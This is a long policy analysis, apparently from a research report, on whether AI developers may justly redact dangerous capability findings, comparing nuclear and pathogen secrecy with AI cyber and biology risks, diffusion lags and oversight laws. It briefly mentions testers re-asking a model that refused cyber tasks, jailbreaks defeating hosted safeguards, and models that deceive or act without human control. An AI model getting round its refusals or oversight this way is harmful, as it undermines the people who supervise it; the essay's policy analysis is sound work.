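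The premise thus holds better for AI than its critics suggest, since defenders can act on capability findings in both fields. But a redaction is justified only if a repair is possible and secrecy helps it. In the cyber case, Anthropic published the general finding but kept the unpatched flaws and the model from the public. The company says its project prompted many other organisations to check their own code with models that were already generally available. Anthropic has an interest in saying this, but companies would plausibly have done less if they had not heard about the danger. The case for delay is stronger in biology if an announcement would alert attackers, and if the people who can improve DNA screening or vaccines already know about the finding.

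### Facilities that did not repair in secret

The premise also assumes that a reactor's owner will fix a weakness once officials have pointed it out privately. The history of the NRC's design basis threat gives reason to doubt this. The design basis threat describes the attackers that a plant's guards must be able to defeat, including their number, weapons and equipment. The NRC keeps the details secret, so the public cannot easily judge whether the standard is high enough.

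After the September 2001 attacks, the NRC reviewed the standard, and in April 2003 it proposed a tougher one with more attackers, more kinds of weapon and a larger vehicle bomb. Shapiro and Siegel, citing a 2006 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, report that the NRC left out certain weapons that intelligence assessments had considered a threat to reactors. It left them out because the industry considered them "prohibitively expensive to defend against". The regulator and the plants both knew about the threat, and the obstacle was the cost.

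Shapiro and Siegel do not claim that the resulting standard was inadequate, but they argue that a company bears only part of the cost of a successful attack, so it will tend to spend less on security than society would want. A regulator can correct this, but the industry may resist or gain too much influence over the regulator. Publicity also lets the public apply pressure.

They credit a series of GAO reports on weak defences at nuclear plants with a key role in overcoming the industry's resistance to stricter standards. They concede that the publicity carried a risk, because a reader could have used a 2004 GAO document and a newspaper article about an allegedly easy security test to infer how many attackers the plants were preparing for. They think the same two sources also helped push the NRC into stronger action. This is their interpretation, and the audits were not the only cause, since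 the NRC had proposed tougher rules by April 2003 and the September 2001 attacks were reason enough to do so.

Many important electrical substations depend on custom-built transformers that can take months to replace. Electricity companies kept few spares because the equipment rarely fails in normal use. According to Shapiro and Siegel, the companies began to take stockpiling seriously only after many published articles had drawn attention to the problem. But Shapiro and Siegel acknowledge that some protective measures disappear when public attention moves elsewhere and private interests reassert themselves.

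These cases weaken the premise in the field where it was supposed to be strongest. Secrecy gives a facility's owner time to make a repair, but it also removes one reason to make it. A developer that cites reactor security to justify a redaction faces the same problem. If the redaction hides the fact that the company's safeguards are weak, customers and legislators cannot press the company to improve them. This does not imply that the NRC should have published guard rosters. The GAO could report that defences were inadequate without listing every gap, although the number of attackers shows that it could not remove all the risk.

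### Who should be told

Selective release means giving information to chosen recipients who can act on it, and it seems to avoid the choice between secrecy and publication. Shapiro and Siegel think it works much better for target-specific information than for general information, because somebody has to match the information with the right expert.

Experts can sometimes identify for themselves which confidential information they could use. The US Census Bureau posts its survey forms and methods online, so researchers know what confidential data it holds and can propose projects that use it. In counterterrorism, outsiders usually don't know what information the government has. Officials must then choose the experts, so they need to understand the system well enough to know whose expertise is relevant and what those people need to see.

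Target-specific information is fairly easy to get to the people who can help with a repair. Officials already know the weakness, so they can tell the owner and a few specialists, who can ask for more information if they need it. It is harder to know who should receive general information, since its value lies in revealing weaknesses that nobody has noticed yet. The managers of US-VISIT had never considered that terrorists might deliberately degrade their own fingerprints, so they never sent performance data to outside experts like Wein and Baveja.

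Shapiro and Siegel add that selective release often works badly even when officials choose the right people. Starting in 2004, President Bush issued several orders to improve the sharing of terrorism information, yet in late 2008 agencies could still invent their own restrictive markings. A local official told Shapiro and Siegel that missing information hindered emergency planning but would not discourage a terrorist.

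#### A coordinator for dangerous capabilities

The 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, which drew on interviews with 66 experts, is in effect a reply to this objection. A government coordinator would receive reports of dangerous capabilities from "finders", meaning developers, outside evaluators, independent researchers and government testers. The coordinator would then pass the reports to defenders, including AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies.

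The proposal deals with the matching problem by assigning experts in advance. Each kind of risk would have a standing working group under a lead agency, and the coordinator would send reports to the whole group. Finders would use a standard form, and an agreed scale would show which reports needed urgent action. The proposal estimates that the coordinator would need about $8 million a year at first to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports.

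They illustrate the system with two hypothetical scenarios:

- **Cyber.** Partway through training a model, a developer finds that it has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA confirms the result and escalates it to the National Security Council, while the developer tightens its own security. Agencies then use the model to find flaws and have them patched. A year later an adversary attacks with a similar model and achieves very little.
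- **Biology.** Academic researchers testing an AI tool for biological design find that it could speed up weapons development and that DNA suppliers' existing checks might miss dangerous orders. A group under the defence or health department confirms the result. Its members may then ask for tighter access to the tool, work with suppliers on better screening and explore whether the tool can help to develop vaccines. Forecasts in the scenario suggest that many others could build a similar model within six to twelve months.

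Only the cyber scenario ends with a failed attack. The biological one ends with a list of measures that agencies could take, which is fair because the repairs are much harder.

According to the proposal, the system can work if malicious actors don't know that the capability exists or cannot get a model that has it. Redacting a capability finding helps keep the capability secret. Project Glasswing relied on restricting access instead, since Anthropic had already made public what Mythos Preview could do. When a developer can control access to the model, the proposal therefore supports redaction less than it may seem to.

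#### What happened to the proposal

In *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security And Public Safety*, a policy memo based on the proposal, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee urged Congress to make the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security the clearinghouse for reports. The bureau already received some test results from developers under a 2023 executive order, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

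The closest match to the proposed coordinator is an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that the White House ordered in 2026. The executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form it with other agencies' help and in voluntary collaboration with industry. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them, and prioritise repairs and the distribution of patches. The order does not mention the 2024 proposal.

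The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle and said it had already begun taking in vulnerabilities. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* adds that open-source software providers are taking part. The announcement did not include the number of flaws patched. Experts interviewed for Geller's (2026) *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government's promises were overblown but that the program could help organisations decide what to patch first.

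Gold Eagle handles flaws in software, which are target-specific, and the order deals with capability findings separately. The National Security Agency is to use classified tests to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. The order rules out using this part to create a mandatory licence. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reports that an earlier draft had called for access up to 90 days before release. Thirty days is enough to patch a typical serious flaw, going by Anthropic's average of two weeks, but far too short to patch thousands.

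The order meets Shapiro and Siegel's objection reasonably well for cyber capabilities, partly by sharing a model rather than the finding. If officials can give software owners a model that searches for hidden weaknesses, they don't need to guess which expert would notice one. The owners know their own systems, and it is clear who should be told about each flaw they find. If the managers of US-VISIT had been able to run a tool that looked for ways to cheat their system, they might not have needed Wein and Baveja to find one.

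The order sets up nothing comparable for biology. The 2024 proposal would partly meet the objection in that field, because officials can identify health agencies, DNA suppliers and vaccine developers in advance. But a closed group could still miss a defence that an outsider would have seen. The objection is strongest for newer risks, such as models that deceive people or act without human control. The proposal acknowledges that no existing agency is clearly responsible for these risks, and would have the coordinator manage them until it found a better owner. A developer that redacts such a finding cannot easily say which defenders it has told instead.

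A coordinator also doesn't give defenders a reason to act. Shapiro and Siegel cite a Congressional Research Service analysis of critical infrastructure, which found that protecting companies from liability makes them more willing to tell the government about weaknesses but less likely to fix them. The 2024 proposal would similarly protect companies from regulatory liability and reputational damage when they report capabilities. That should produce more reports, but it could also recreate the problem with the reactor standard, where the regulator and the industry both knew about a threat and outsiders could not push them to deal with it.

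One partial remedy is to publish statistics on repairs while keeping the weaknesses secret. Anthropic's public dashboard for open-source software shows how many flaws have reached each stage between discovery and patching. Knowing that maintainers had fixed 75 of 530 serious flaws is of little use to an attacker, but it lets anyone see that the maintainers need help. Gold Eagle could publish similar figures, and a coordinator for biological findings could report how many warnings it had passed on and how many had led to a change in screening.

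## How long a secret lasts when others can find it

Secrecy gives defenders time only while attackers lack the information, so the third premise depends on how soon outsiders would discover that information on their own. Critics of the comparison with AI expect outsiders to discover a model's capabilities quickly, since anyone with the model can test it.

### Who gains from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe list three ways an attacker could get a piece of knowledge even if a researcher withholds it: discovering it, hearing it from other attackers, or reading it when another research group publishes it. They want researchers to disregard the chance that another group will publish, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Otherwise every group could justify publishing by pointing to the others. This is sensible advice for setting a norm, but a developer who wants to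 know how much time a redaction will gain still has to consider what others will publish.

Publication matters most to people who are skilled enough to use a result but could not have produced it, because less skilled people cannot apply it and more skilled people would probably have found it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone", and its width depends on the kind of knowledge. It extends up to nearly every other expert when only a handful of the world's best scientists could make the discovery, and down to amateurs when the publication includes ready-made attack code. In an AI publication, the scientific idea is most useful to strong groups that narrowly missed it, the code to weaker groups, and the trained parameters to people who cannot afford to train a model.

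A capability finding is hard to produce properly. Anthropic's bioweapons trial, for example, needed a control group and outside graders. Using the finding takes almost no skill, since a reader only has to conclude that a model is worth asking. Many people who could not produce the finding could therefore use it, although most of them would gain little. Novices would probably gain the most because, unlike experts, they can't judge whether a model's answer about a virus is right. A published result showing that such answers are usually reliable would give them confidence they could not get by testing the model themselves.

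The same reasoning applies to defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that large technology companies such as Facebook employ many AI researchers and may well discover a threat on their own. But a small company that makes DNA to order may learn of a danger only by reading a report.

### Why secrecy works better for a guarded site

In 2004 the law professor Peter Swire tried to reconcile the programmers' slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the military's slogan that loose lips sink ships. In his model, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the effect of disclosure depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Supporters of open-source software assume that it helps attackers little and defenders a lot. The military assumes the reverse, because its commanders already know who the defenders are and can order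 them to improve the defences. Swire calls the case where both gain a lot "information sharing" and the case where neither gains much "the public domain".

Secrecy hinders attackers more when a defence has what Swire calls high uniqueness. A hidden defence works best the first time somebody attacks it. It works less well if attackers can try often and easily, and if they learn a lot from each attempt.

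Aitel (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, quotes Swire's example of a hidden pit that an intruder has 11 chances in 12 of falling into. As an invented extension of this example, suppose that twelve paths lead to a building and eleven of them have a pit. An intruder with one attempt has about an 8 percent chance of getting through. An intruder who survived every fall but forgot where the pits were would need twelve attempts on average. One who remembered them would need six or seven on average, and never more than twelve.

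Attackers can often probe firewalls, mass-market programs and encryption algorithms easily and repeatedly, and a hacker can buy a program and attack a private copy. A raid on a reactor is much closer to a single attempt, because guards may kill or capture the raiders and the operator can change the defences before anyone tries again.

Swire treats this as a difference of degree. Aitel, who worked in computer security, rejected the whole approach as "academic fluff" and argued that analogies with the physical world fail. Aitel pointed out that people notice when somebody steals their chair but may not know when somebody has hacked them. This is a good point, but it fits Swire's model fairly well, because attackers lose little by making an attempt that nobody notices.

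A more practical difficulty is estimating how much attackers learn. Shostack, in *Swire on Disclosure*, warned that defenders who underestimate this will make bad decisions, for example by assuming that an attack will take weeks to work out. Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard. Swire had also compared the open-source view to the strong form of the efficient markets hypothesis, which holds that share prices already reflect all information, public or private. If attackers were that well informed, they would learn nothing new from disclosure. Shostack replied that attackers need only enough information to succeed, and that it is hard to know how well their underground market supplies it. Swire conceded that if attackers can manage with incomplete information, there is less reason to withhold it.

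An open-weight model has very little uniqueness in this sense. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long attempt cost $46 with GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less successful. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's shorter cyber tasks, the testers asked again. A customer of a hosted model could not experiment as freely, because the host can watch for misuse.

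### How often others find the same flaw

Researchers have measured independent discovery most carefully for software flaws. Suppose that other people find a given flaw at a constant rate λ. The chance that at least one of them has found it by time t is then:

1 − e^(−λt)

If the chance that someone else finds the secret within a year is 5.76 percent, λ is about 0.059 per year and the chance within 90 days is about 1.5 percent. If the one-year chance is 20 percent, λ is about 0.22 per year and the 90-day chance is about 5 percent.

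*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, used data on more than 200 exploits for zero-day flaws (flaws with no public patch) that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. In the median year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76 percent of the flaws in the group's stock.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got higher figures by counting duplicate reports to software makers. Their sample contained 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Of these flaws, 12.7 percent had been reported independently by at least two parties.

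The table compares the 90-day risk that a constant rate would predict with what each study measured.

| Flaws | Found by others within a year | 90 days, if the rate were constant | 90 days, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private stock (Ablon and Bogart) | 5.8% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Chrome (Herr and colleagues) | 10.2% | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| Android (Herr and colleagues) | 21.9% | 5.9% | 20.2% |

The constant rate badly underestimates the early risk for Chrome and Android, where most rediscoveries came within three months. One explanation is that some flaws are much easier to find than others. If, for example, other people found the easiest fifth of flaws within three months and nobody found the rest for years, the share rediscovered would rise to 20 percent and then stop, much as Android's did. A flaw that had stayed secret for three months would then probably be a hard one. However, people have little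 reason to report a flaw after a patch appears, so the data may also miss later discoveries.

In the private stock, the measured risk was lower than it would be at the constant rate. This may be because both figures are medians, and a few periods with many discoveries barely change a median. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average. At a constant rate, that would imply a yearly risk of about 13 percent, more than twice the risk in the median year.

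The studies differ partly because they asked different questions. Ablon and Bogart looked at how often the public finds flaws that a skilled private group has collected. That collection may be much like an intelligence agency's. Herr and colleagues looked at how often any two people report the same flaw. Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and told nobody. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that such attackers are what most worries critics of government secrecy. Records can also miss rediscoveries. In 2014 two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's list credits only one of them. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, an exploit seller said the average shelf life was closer to one year. If so, the 90-day risk would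 be about 22 percent, assuming a constant rate.

#### What AI has changed

These figures predate AI's ability to find serious flaws in large numbers. In April 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Willy Tarreau, a developer on the Linux kernel's security list. Tarreau said that reports to the list had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day, and that most of the new ones were correct. He also saw duplicate reports daily, "something that never happened before". Another kernel developer, Greg KH (2026), confirmed in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it takes to get a fix into the code.

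In their documentation, the Linux kernel's developers now instruct anyone who finds a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called handling them on a private list "a waste of time for everybody involved", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*.

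If one report in ten had a duplicate within five days, the risk of a duplicate within 90 days would be about 85 percent at a constant rate. This number is only an illustration, and probably too high, because people using similar tools will tend to find the same easy flaws first. The kernel developers have described what they see but have not published a rate comparable to those of 2017. Some of the increase must also come from more searching. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities fixed in each kernel release has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000. Still, the developers agree that an embargo on a flaw found with AI now protects much less than it used to.

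Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model, analyzed fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working exploits that needed one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each.

Software is vulnerable to this kind of search because attackers can read the code or at least run the program. Nobody can work out a reactor's duress codes by running a model for longer, although someone might use a model to infer parts of a plant's layout from public records. AI has therefore weakened the third premise a good deal for software, but much less for the facilities the premise was meant to describe.

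### How soon others have the same capability

Other developers can build models with the ability described in a capability finding. Separately, people can learn that an existing model has that ability. Redacting a passage slows other developers only if the passage would help them build the ability.

The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in any model and its appearance in models that others control. If, to use invented numbers, the lag is 6 months and defenders need 18 months to prepare, even perfect secrecy covers at most a third of the time they need. A software patch that takes two weeks fits easily within the same lag.

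Most measurements of the lag compare open-weight models with the best closed ones. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, put the average lag at three months in October 2025. Its May 2026 figure, for the period since January, was four months. AISI reported in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on tests of separate cyber skills and almost seven on simulated networks. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than skill tests and cannot always tell why a model got stuck. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated the cyber lag at six to seven months, using GLM-5.3.

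These estimates agree fairly well, but they do not mean that anyone will be able to download a model as good as today's best in half a year. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release but "still significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. The lag can also grow suddenly. Epoch AI calculated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in cyber capabilities, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump.

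AISI also says that its results cannot be applied to other capabilities, so they can't be used to estimate the lag in biology. Similar lags do occur elsewhere, and open-weight models were about seven months behind even in Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. But a model needs different knowledge to help with a pathogen, and a developer can leave dangerous biology papers out of the training data.

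The measurements start from a closed model's release, but its developer may have discovered the capability earlier, during testing. A developer that keeps a model unreleased therefore has a longer lead than the measured one. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models' performance within a year, so people may soon be able to run a model of similar strength at home, where not even a cloud company would see how they were using it.

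#### Distillation

One way for a developer to catch up is distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. The developer needs only enough access to ask the questions, not the stronger model's parameters or training data.

In April 2026 Epoch AI examined whether Chinese companies and developers of open models could compete with the frontier through talent and methods such as distillation. The lag estimates cannot be used to answer this, because they compare finished models rather than how developers made them. A follower that distils a model could have the same lag as one that trains independently.

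Distillation requires access to the model being copied. If it accounts for much of the catching up, a developer can lengthen the lag by limiting who uses its model or by detecting accounts that collect answers in bulk. Redacting the safety report would not slow distillation, since a competitor can copy a model's skill in chemistry without having read that the model has it.

#### Repeating the test

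Outsiders can learn of a capability long before anyone else builds a model that has it, because independent groups can run their own tests once a model is on sale. Epoch AI used about fifteen benchmarks to check Anthropic's statements about Mythos Preview, and AISI and CAISI both tested GLM-5.2. If a developer had cut a similar result from its report, the result would have stayed secret only until one of these groups published its own.

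Safeguards limit this argument. Anthropic ran its bioweapons trial on a version of Claude without safeguards, which the public cannot use. An outsider who tests the public version will often measure how well the safeguards work and learn little about the model's underlying ability. The third premise therefore holds better than critics suggest for a hosted model with strong safeguards. It fails once someone finds a reliable jailbreak or an open-weight model has the same ability.

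### GPT-2 and its replication

GPT-2 shows how a small team can end a developer's lead. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 and released larger versions in stages over several months. In August, two Brown University students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the largest one, which OpenAI did not release until November. Their announcement was titled "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too". According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the students wanted to show that a malicious person could easily do the same, which would make partial publication futile.

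A team at the University of Washington took a different approach with Grover, a model it built to generate fake news so that researchers could study the threat. It published the code and at first gave the larger trained versions only to researchers who asked by email, then released them to everyone several months later. The team assumed that malicious actors could easily build their own model anyway.

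The replication shows that even a team with few resources could catch up in about six months. The team did not discover the method independently, however, because OpenAI had already published a paper on it and announced that it worked. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argue that many people may be able to rebuild a model from a paper, but very few outside AI research could have had the original idea. They add that it is a mistake to consider only the most capable wrongdoers, since many weaker groups would need the publication even if a government might not.

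OpenAI told the public that its model could write convincing text but withheld the model itself. A developer that redacts a capability finding while selling the model instead withholds information about what the model can do. The students' success is therefore good evidence that withholding a model delays others for only a limited time, but weaker evidence about withholding a finding.

### The news that something is possible

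OpenAI's announcement probably helped the students even apart from the technical paper, because they knew that the project could succeed. Searchers normally risk looking for something that doesn't exist. Suppose a search costs $1 million, success would be worth $5 million, and the searchers think they have a 10 percent chance. The expected return is $500,000, so they don't start. If they hear that somebody else has succeeded and raise their estimate to 80 percent, the expected return is $4 million. The news contains no instructions, but the search is now worth the cost, and the searchers will be less likely to give up after early failures.

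News can also narrow the search. In another invented example, exactly one of ten equally promising methods works. A team that tries them in turn will need 5.5 attempts on average, but only one if it learns which method works. A precise announcement can therefore save others more work than a vague one.

In an example from Herr and colleagues, anyone who had followed the researchers Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich in the months before mid-2017 would have concluded that Microsoft's Malware Protection Engine contained flaws and was a good place to look for more. Herr and colleagues doubt that later discoveries of this kind count as independent. Their data may show the same effect. Most duplicate reports for Chrome, whose record of flaws is more public, came soon after the first report, often within a week, while only 20 of Android's 77 rediscovered flaws had a duplicate in the same month.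 Other differences between the two projects, such as how long each takes to issue a patch, could also explain this.

The effect is strongest when the news is surprising and shows people where to look, as when the first atomic bombs showed other governments that such a weapon would work. Few people would now be surprised to hear that models can help with biology, but it would be more useful to an attacker to hear that a model can help with a particular step that experts had thought too difficult. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that each had separately found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, they named no algorithms.

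Disclosing a redaction, as Anthropic's policy and California's law require, can have the same effect on a smaller scale, because it shows readers that a result exists. If a developer cuts passages only when the results are alarming, readers can infer an alarming result from the gap. The developer can prevent this inference by always removing the same kind of detail, such as task-by-task scores in biology, whatever the results. However, the public then loses the harmless results too.

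### Two readings of a short lead

Rapid diffusion seems to support the view that secrecy about capabilities is pointless. If others will have the same ability in four to seven months, and outsiders can test a released model much sooner, a redaction protects very little. Meanwhile, the public cannot judge whether the developer is managing the risk, and the redacted passage may never be published.

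Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as "preparation time", when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others have similar capabilities without safeguards. If the lead is only a few months, losing one of them is serious. Attackers are at their greatest disadvantage during this period, and defenders can find and patch the flaws that an attacker with a similar model would look for later. Even if D is much longer than L, an early start may let defenders protect the most important systems first.

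This second argument is persuasive about the value of the lead, but the lead comes mostly from controlling the model. Keeping the finding secret helps only if publishing it would speed up competitors or alert attackers who could already use the model. It does harm if, as a result, defenders don't know that they should prepare.

Suppose the lag is six months. If a developer redacts the finding and most defenders therefore start three months late, they have three months to prepare. If it publishes and the news helps competitors finish a month sooner, defenders have five months. On these invented numbers, publication is better because defenders start three months earlier and the lag shrinks by only one month. If the important defenders already know through selective release, publication just leaves them a month less to prepare. This rough calculation ignores attackers who could use the existing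 model at once, so it suits a restricted model such as Mythos Preview better than one on general sale.

Nobody has measured how much an announcement shortens the lag. The effect is probably small for cyber capabilities, because developers everywhere already train models to write code and have commercial reasons to continue. It could be much larger for an ability few people had thought of pursuing, and a developer that found one would have a better case for telling defenders privately first.

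## What licensing adds to secrecy

If a developer withholds a finding, even for a few months, the public needs some assurance that the developer is using the time well. According to the fourth premise, regulators in the older fields provide that assurance because they can read the whole secret and order changes. Critics of the comparison say that AI developers answer to no such regulator. As of December 2026, that is largely true in the United States but much less so in the European Union.

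### What a licence does for a secret

A laboratory's registration under the select agent law works much like a reactor's licence, since the government can refuse or revoke either.

Registration gives the government a record of who holds what. The U.S. Code requires a national database of registered laboratories, their locations and the agents they have, with details that help identify a particular stock and its source. If a pathogen turned up where it shouldn't, investigators would know which laboratories to check first.

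A licence also brings rules about who may see or handle what it covers. Under the eCFR text, people who want to read Safeguards Information normally need a reason to know it, an FBI criminal history check, and a background check or similar evidence that they are trustworthy. The plant's operator applies much of this itself. According to the rule reproduced at FindLaw, the operator reviews what the FBI sends and decides whether to grant access. The government keeps more control over access to pathogens. A laboratory decides who has a legitimate need to work with an agent, but it must send those people's names to the Attorney General, who searches criminal, immigration and national security databases. The laboratory must turn away anyone the Attorney General identifies as a restricted person and resubmit the names at least every five years.

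These rules can also give critics access to a plant's security information, and the operator doesn't have the final say. People who take part in an NRC hearing, for example to oppose a plant's licence, can ask to read a document containing Safeguards Information. Whoever created the document decides whether they need to know what it contains, unless the NRC's staff also hold a copy, in which case the staff decide. The hearing's presiding officer settles any dispute.

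Regulators can check the facts for themselves and act on them. The Secretary may inspect registered laboratories, and the NRC stations inspectors permanently at reactor sites. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. A laboratory that breaks the select agent rules can lose its registration, and an organisation can face a penalty of up to $500,000. The laboratory can ask the Secretary to review a revocation and can then go to court, where a judge may examine sensitive evidence in private.

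A regulator that has these powers may not use them. In 2007 the NRC received a complaint that security guards at Peach Bottom were sleeping on duty. It passed the complaint to the plant's owner, which reported that it could not confirm it. The NRC had inspectors at the site and the authority to close the plant, but it investigated seriously only after a guard's video of sleeping colleagues reached a New York television station.

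The public also did not have to rely entirely on the regulator. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the NRC kept documents in public reading rooms to address the concerns of people who lived near a plant. The Federation knew of no case in which these documents had contributed to a security hazard.

### Who reads the full text of an AI safety report

A mixture of laws, voluntary commitments and private contracts covers frontier AI. The main laws are California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Union's AI Act, which has a Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The US federal government has a testing programme and an accord with six companies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The table compares these arrangements with the two older ones.

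| Arrangement | Who outside the company reads the full text | What outsiders can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor licence | NRC staff and inspectors | Repairs, or a shutdown |
| Select agent registration | Federal inspectors | Compliance, fines, loss of registration |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody by default | Fines, if the attorney general sues |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody by default | Fines, and any further duties the new office adds |
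| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office | Documents, tests, changes, withdrawal from the market |
| White House accord | Possibly an auditor whom the company hires | Nothing |
| US testing before release | Officials get the model, and not necessarily the report | Nothing under the order itself |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Evaluators, within agreed limits | Nothing, though they can publish |

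#### The state laws

California and New York have the same redaction clause, and neither state requires the developer to hand over what it cuts. California's law provides for penalties of up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50 (2025). An unnecessary redaction would presumably break the law, but an official who has only the redacted version can hardly tell whether a cut was necessary. The attorney general could probably demand the full text in an investigation, which may be why developers have to keep it. Even then, the maximum penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, since the law's definition of "large" starts at $500 million.

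The states receive some information that the public doesn't. Under the text at AGORA, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, while New York allows 72 hours. Martinez, in a law review comment, points out that California's redaction clause applies only to published documents, so a developer can't rely on it when it writes to the state. That limit helps the state less than it might, because the developer chooses what goes into the summary.

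New York has a requirement that looks more like a licence. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years. The statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, but doesn't have to mention what any model can do. The Act doesn't require a developer to pass a safety test before filing. A developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, on top of any other penalties. New York will therefore know who the large developers are, which is the first thing a licence achieves, but it won't know much more about their models than the public does.

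This could change, because the Act lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services consider further reporting requirements and mentions having developers submit their safety frameworks. The office could probably ask for unredacted versions.

An earlier New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act would have required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also gave the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to that protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. The governor then negotiated an amendment, signed in March 2026, that brought the Act "more in line" with California's, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment removed the right of access before the law took effect.

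Congress may build on these laws. In a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) describes OpenAI's June 2026 proposal to codify recent and pending state laws in federal law, which the company calls "reverse federalism". If Congress copied the redaction clauses unchanged, federal officials would have no right to the full text either.

#### The European Union

The European arrangement comes closest to satisfying the premise. The AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter gives its safety framework and a report on each model, generally unredacted, to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission. The developer need only publish summaries, and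 only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks. The summaries may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

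California requires a developer to publish its framework and summaries of its assessments, and gives officials little more than the public gets, while the EU gives officials nearly everything but may give the public less than California does. The premise supports the EU's approach, since redacting the public version is easier to defend when a regulator has the whole report.

The Code is not a licence, though, because the developer only has to submit the report by the time the model goes on the market and doesn't have to wait for approval. Signing is also voluntary. Meta declined in 2025, and a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The enforcement powers are only a few months old, so there is little evidence of how well the AI Office reads what it receives.

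#### The White House accord

President Trump called the September 2026 accord "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by an independent board committee. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

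The accord had no deadlines until December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

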